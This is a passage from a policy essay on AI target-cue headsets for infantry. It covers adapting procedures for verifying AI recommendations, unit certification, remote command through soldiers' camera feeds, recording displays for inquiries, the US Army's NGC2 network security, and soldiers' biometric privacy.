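Under the article's call-and-response, the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and any warning about its data. The commander acknowledges each item by name before authorising the strike. On patrol, the call might be "armed person, point five four, model seven, data unverified". If the call and the reply take four seconds each, a man walking across the street will have gone 11 metres before anyone decides. The patrol leader could instead read out the model and data warning before setting off, so that soldiers on the street would only need to say what they see for themselves, such as "box on the left, I see a hoe".

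The bias flag marks a recommendation as suspect because an ally supplied it, nobody knows where its training data came from, or someone recently updated the model. The flag changes what staff must write down and when they must review the recommendation, but it does not stop the strike. Those changes don't help a soldier who is about to fire. If a headset received daily updates, every box on its display would carry a flag, and soldiers would soon ignore the flags. A worn system needs fewer flags with stronger consequences. For example, the display could draw a dashed box around anyone detected only by a distant drone, and orders could forbid firing at a dashed box until the soldier has seen the person in it.

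The "second pair of eyes" rule requires another person to approve AI-recommended strikes above a threshold, such as a set level of estimated risk to civilians. Nobody calculates that risk for a rifle shot, so a patrol would need a simpler test. It could require a second soldier, with the cues switched off, to agree before anyone fires at a marked person who is not an immediate threat. This could work at a checkpoint or in an ambush, but would rarely work when someone is already shooting.

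The legal officer's script has five questions:

- Can we tell that the target is lawful from evidence independent of the AI?
- Is the expected civilian harm proportionate?
- Where did the data come from, and which flags apply?
- Do Australian rules authorise the strike, whatever the ally's rules allow?
- What would you ask if you had ten more seconds?

The first question would fit on a soldier's rules card as "Would I shoot this man if there were no box?" The last question is also useful on patrol, because a squad leader can sometimes gain ten seconds by ordering everyone behind a wall. The lawyer could help most at the briefing before the patrol, by explaining what soldiers must see for themselves before they fire.

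The last draft, an after-action review, needs the least adaptation because it happens after the fighting. The unit records the model, its confidence, how staff checked the target and any data flag, and a higher headquarters looks for patterns. However, only a strike triggers the review, so it would have missed the 22 false alarms reported to the captain in the hypothetical case. A patrol version should include false boxes that nobody fired at. It should also count all the boxes, since 22 errors in 30 would make the detector nearly useless, while 22 in 3,000 might be very good.

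The article warns that the AI can distort staff's judgment even when they follow a procedure correctly. Soldiers could recite a confidence score every day without letting it change a decision. A unit could check for this by inserting false recommendations into exercises and counting how many soldiers reject them.

### Certifying the unit

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a CSET report (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), recommends a fuller set of measures. It covers software for higher-level decisions and explicitly excludes aids that select tactical targets, such as an assault rifle's guidance system. Its recommendations still suit worn systems because they deal more with people and organisations than with software.

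The report recommends that leaders regularly certify whole units in the use of their AI, as well as training and testing individual operators. An infantry company might have to show, on an exercise street where most of the detector's cues are false, that its soldiers shoot no more unarmed figures with the cues on than with them off. The certificate should lapse when the company moves somewhere very different, receives a substantially changed detector or replaces many of its soldiers.

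Each unit would also have a responsible AI officer, modelled on the safety officers that units already have. This officer would advise users, pass on new guidance and report incidents to a higher authority. In the farmer's case, the captain's 22 reports would have gone to someone whose job was to pursue them. But the proposal does not give the officer power to suspend a system. In a rifle company, the job might go to a lieutenant with several other duties, who would be reluctant to contradict the captain. It would help if the officer could report directly to someone outside the company.

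The reports would go into a central repository that developers, analysts and other users could search. Probasco and colleagues want the military to consider publishing some of them so that other armies can avoid the same mistakes. That would be valuable, but an enemy who read that a detector overlooks men carrying ladders could carry ladders to avoid detection. An army could share such details with allies immediately and publish them once it had fixed the fault.

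### The colonel in the soldier's headset

The US Army's manual on mission command, ADP 6-0, justifies leaving decisions to subordinates by stating that "no single person is ever sufficiently informed" to make every important decision in combat. A commander with live video may start to feel informed enough to make those decisions for them.

Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat*, by Major Wayne Culbreth, describes how a brigade's staff can watch a company's drones in real time and type instructions into a platoon leader's device. Culbreth worries that this tempts senior officers to act as "general squad leaders". A brigade commander may have 150 staff to interpret the information, while the company's captain sees much the same information on a tablet in a basement under shellfire, with only an executive officer, a first sergeant and a radio operator to help, all of whom have other work to do.

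Headset cameras would let senior officers direct individual soldiers. Suppose a colonel seven kilometres away opens a soldier's camera feed, sees a box around a man and types "engage". The soldier might treat this as a second opinion, although the colonel has seen only the same box in a smaller, slightly delayed picture. The squad leader, who may have spoken to the man that morning, might not know about the colonel's message.

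Some historical evidence supports this concern. *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) studied US forces between 1989 and 1993. The researchers scored doctrines, technologies and operations as −1, 0 or +1 according to whether each hindered or helped mission command, then added up the scores. Technology at the tactical level mostly supported subordinates' initiative, while networks linking levels of command were associated with lower trust between those levels. The scores depend on the researchers' judgment, and the study cannot show that the technology caused the change in trust. But the distinction is useful for assessing a headset, which would give the soldier night vision and a map and also send the soldier's camera feed to headquarters.

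The opposing argument is that shared information lets subordinates act more freely. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, argue that networks and AI add to mission command without replacing it, if the Army teaches its leaders to use them. In the 2028 battle they imagine, software suggests where to fight, and platoon leaders refine the suggestions and issue their own orders. Shared information could also have simpler benefits. A squad leader who can see that the next squad is behind a wall can move without asking permission, and a captain who can see the squad's position doesn't need to interrupt to ask for a report.

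Jensen and Kwon are probably right that the technology need not centralise command, but their example is fictional and education alone may not stop a worried colonel from intervening. Culbreth also accepts the need for digital command systems, and wants software permissions to enforce the level of control that doctrine calls for. For worn systems, an army could share positions freely but let the squad leader decide when headquarters may watch a soldier's video. It could also let a distant commander send a soldier an urgent "stop" while routing every order to attack through the squad leader. In the Khowst shooting, someone who could see that the targets were Rangers could have used such a signal. But a mistaken "stop" could get a soldier killed, so soldiers would still need to be free to defend themselves.

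Live video may also allow a court to conclude that a commander knew, or should have known, more about what her soldiers were doing. A company of 120 soldiers would produce 8,640 hours of video in a 72-hour mission. No captain could watch all of it, so a court should not assume that she knew everything it showed. But if she had watched one soldier repeatedly fire at marked people without checking them, she could hardly claim to have had no warning, and she could have told him to stop.

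Some commanders might therefore prefer not to look at their soldiers' video. An army could discourage this by requiring them to review a short sample after each patrol, which would be more manageable than watching every feed live.

### What an inquiry would need

Investigators would need to reconstruct what the soldier saw and what the soldier did in response. Each of these records would answer a different question:

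| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The overlay and the scene behind it | What did the display show the soldier? |
| The confidence score and threshold | How uncertain was the detection? |
| The software version and settings | Did other headsets have the same fault? |
| The times of the box and the shot, on one clock | Did the box appear before the soldier fired? |
| The soldier's response, such as dismissing the box or firing | Did the soldier question the detection? |
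| A list of everyone who opened the feed | Which commanders were watching? |

Timestamps need particular care. If the headset's clock is a second ahead of the rifle's, a box that appeared half a second before the shot will seem to have appeared half a second after it. The inquiry might wrongly conclude that the detector did not influence the shot.

Saving the overlay itself would be safer than relying on investigators to recreate it by running the camera footage through the same model again. Recreating it would require the exact model version and settings, and the result could still differ from what the soldier saw if the headset had skipped frames or drawn the box late.

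This need not take much storage. If the software draws ten boxes 30 times a second and uses 40 bytes to record each one, a 72-hour mission produces about 3 gigabytes of data. Continuous video at 5 megabits per second would take up 162 gigabytes. The headset could record every box but keep video only from the two minutes before and after a shot, as many car cameras do after a collision. Soldiers would also need a button to save footage of near misses, because the headset would not save it automatically unless someone fired.

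The headset could store an encrypted record and upload it back at base, because sending it immediately would use power and could reveal the soldier's position, though a record kept only on the headset might not survive the fight. Neither the soldier's company nor the manufacturer should be able to alter the record, since either might be at fault.

### The Army's memo on its command network

The US Army already has a network that could carry some of this information. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), its planned equipment includes the chest-worn Nett Warrior.

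An internal Army memo dated 5 September 2025 said the Army should treat the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk". Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*, reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The system did not log what users did, and the memo said "we cannot see what users are doing". The Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

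Without a log, investigators could not have told from the system's records whether a colonel had opened a particular soldier's feed. An officer could have watched the video and denied it, or not watched it and been unable to prove that.

Anduril, which led the prototype's development, called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already addressed the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That may be true, but it does not address the memo's wider complaints about access and logging. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, told Stone in early October that the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

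The Army had added further protections by the time it tested NGC2 in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that security teams scan software continuously and review every application before soldiers use it. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and quarantined it automatically. Soldiers can also now log in once instead of repeatedly typing long passwords while wearing gloves in a moving vehicle.

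These are improvements, but Axios does not mention a log of users' actions, though the Army may have added one without saying so. The new protections also create practical problems. If an enemy captures a device whose owner has already logged in, the Army needs a quick way to lock it. If the monitoring software quarantines the application that shows friendly positions, the display must indicate that this information is missing, or the empty map could mislead soldiers.

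### Working without the display

Soldiers at the Mojave exercise faced a milder version of this problem. Axios reports that connectivity faults temporarily cut some of them off from parts of NGC2, and that others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their new tablets. Andrew Metrick, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, had already urged the military to assume that "our communications are going to break and fail" in places (Losey, 2023, *Military must train to fight when communications break down*).

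The Army has tested NGC2 for this, but perhaps not hard enough. GAO cites an Army evaluation from early 2026, which found that the communications equipment was resilient but that the test had not stressed it to its full capacity. According to the evaluation, later tests would focus more on jammed and interrupted connections.

Another article on The Cove describes a slower danger called "cognitive debt", in which commanders who rely on an AI adviser gradually lose their skills. If the AI then fails, they may panic. The article compares this to the decline of map and compass skills, and suggests that armies would struggle to avoid it. Regular practice without the AI would at least reduce it. A company could run some exercises without displays and others in which an instructor cuts off the displays halfway through a fight. The second kind matters because soldiers have to notice the loss, decide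 which information they can still trust and carry on.

Soldiers also need clear authority to switch the cues off themselves. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders decide when and where a system is suitable, and that they be able to reverse the decision when conditions change. They cite the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a ship's gun that can fire autonomously, though crews enable that setting only under strict conditions. A ground commander could similarly allow target cues in open country by day and forbid them among farmers at dusk.

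Any soldier should be able to turn off their own cues at once, and a squad leader should be able to turn them off for the whole squad, because a foot patrol cannot always wait for the captain. The order could require the captain's permission only to turn the cues back on after a suspected fault. The switch has to leave night vision and the map working, because few soldiers would use it if it turned those off too. An army should also promise not to punish a soldier merely for turning the cues off, even if the detector might have found a gunman whom the soldier missed.

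### The soldier's own data

Some of the best evidence about a shooting is also personal data about the soldier. If the headset tracks his eyes, investigators can see whether he looked at the farmer's hands or only at the box. A heart-rate sensor might show that he was frightened. Neither would prove what he was thinking, since he could have looked at the hoe without noticing it, and a racing heart may mean that he had been running.

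Over months, the same data could show which soldiers tire quickly, panic under fire or have an undiagnosed illness. The second Cove article describes a hypothetical AI adviser that has trained beside a commander for years and can detect when fatigue or excitement is distorting the commander's judgment. The article presents this as an advantage, but an enemy who stole the adviser's record of the commander could learn when to attack, and an army might use it to deny the commander a promotion. The article also raises the question of whether the adviser should pass to a successor if the commander dies, who would then also receive the dead officer's psychological profile.

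Soldiers cannot freely refuse equipment they are ordered to wear, so asking for their consent would do little to protect them. Strict limits on access would do more. Under the access rules described in the 2025 memo, any authorised NGC2 user could have looked up a private's heart rate if the system had held it. Even data without names can be dangerous. In 2018 a public map from the fitness company Strava revealed the running routes of soldiers at overseas bases.

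Edwards (2025) reports that Garciga has told the US Army to ensure its AI tools follow rules on record-keeping, privacy and freedom of information. These rules are general, so armies still face hard choices about worn systems. An army might keep records of boxes and software versions for years, but delete gaze and heart-rate data after 30 days unless someone reports an incident. It could also bar the use of that data in promotion decisions.

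It is harder to decide whether investigators may use the data to punish the soldier. US military safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality so that they will speak openly, but factual evidence such as flight-recorder data still goes to a separate legal inquiry. The same approach for headsets would preserve evidence of crimes. But soldiers who fear the recording may cover the sensor, or glance at every box just so the record shows they did.

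### What armies have adopted

| Measure | Public evidence of adoption |
|---|---|
| The five Australian procedures | None |
| Unit certification for AI | None for infantry using worn systems |
| Responsible AI officers | Partly adopted in Britain |
| Central repository of AI incidents | The Pentagon was still developing its reporting process in April 2025 |
| Security scans and automatic quarantine | In use on the US Army's NGC2 |
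| Full recording of what a worn display showed | None |
| Rules on who may watch a soldier's headset feed | None |
| Specific limits on storing soldiers' gaze data | None |

Armies may have unpublished rules for some of these, particularly in special forces. Civilian agencies and higher headquarters are further ahead than infantry units. For example, Probasco and colleagues single out the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, as an early leader in qualifying and certifying its AI users.

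Britain has gone furthest in appointing responsible AI officers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 defence organisations, including the British Army, that have each named a senior officer. These officers oversee policies, training and annual assurance statements, but the ministry describes their role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". It also reports early success with working-level officers who can raise problems with the senior ones, and cites the CSET report in support, but does not say whether any of these working-level officers serve in a rifle company.

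The US Army is already delivering NGC2 to I Corps, its headquarters for operations in the Indo-Pacific (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The corps hopes to have the system across its formation by the end of September 2027, but *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that this depends on resources. GAO says the Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. In far less time, and before the headsets arrive, the Army could write a one-page drill for false boxes and decide who may open a soldier's video feed.
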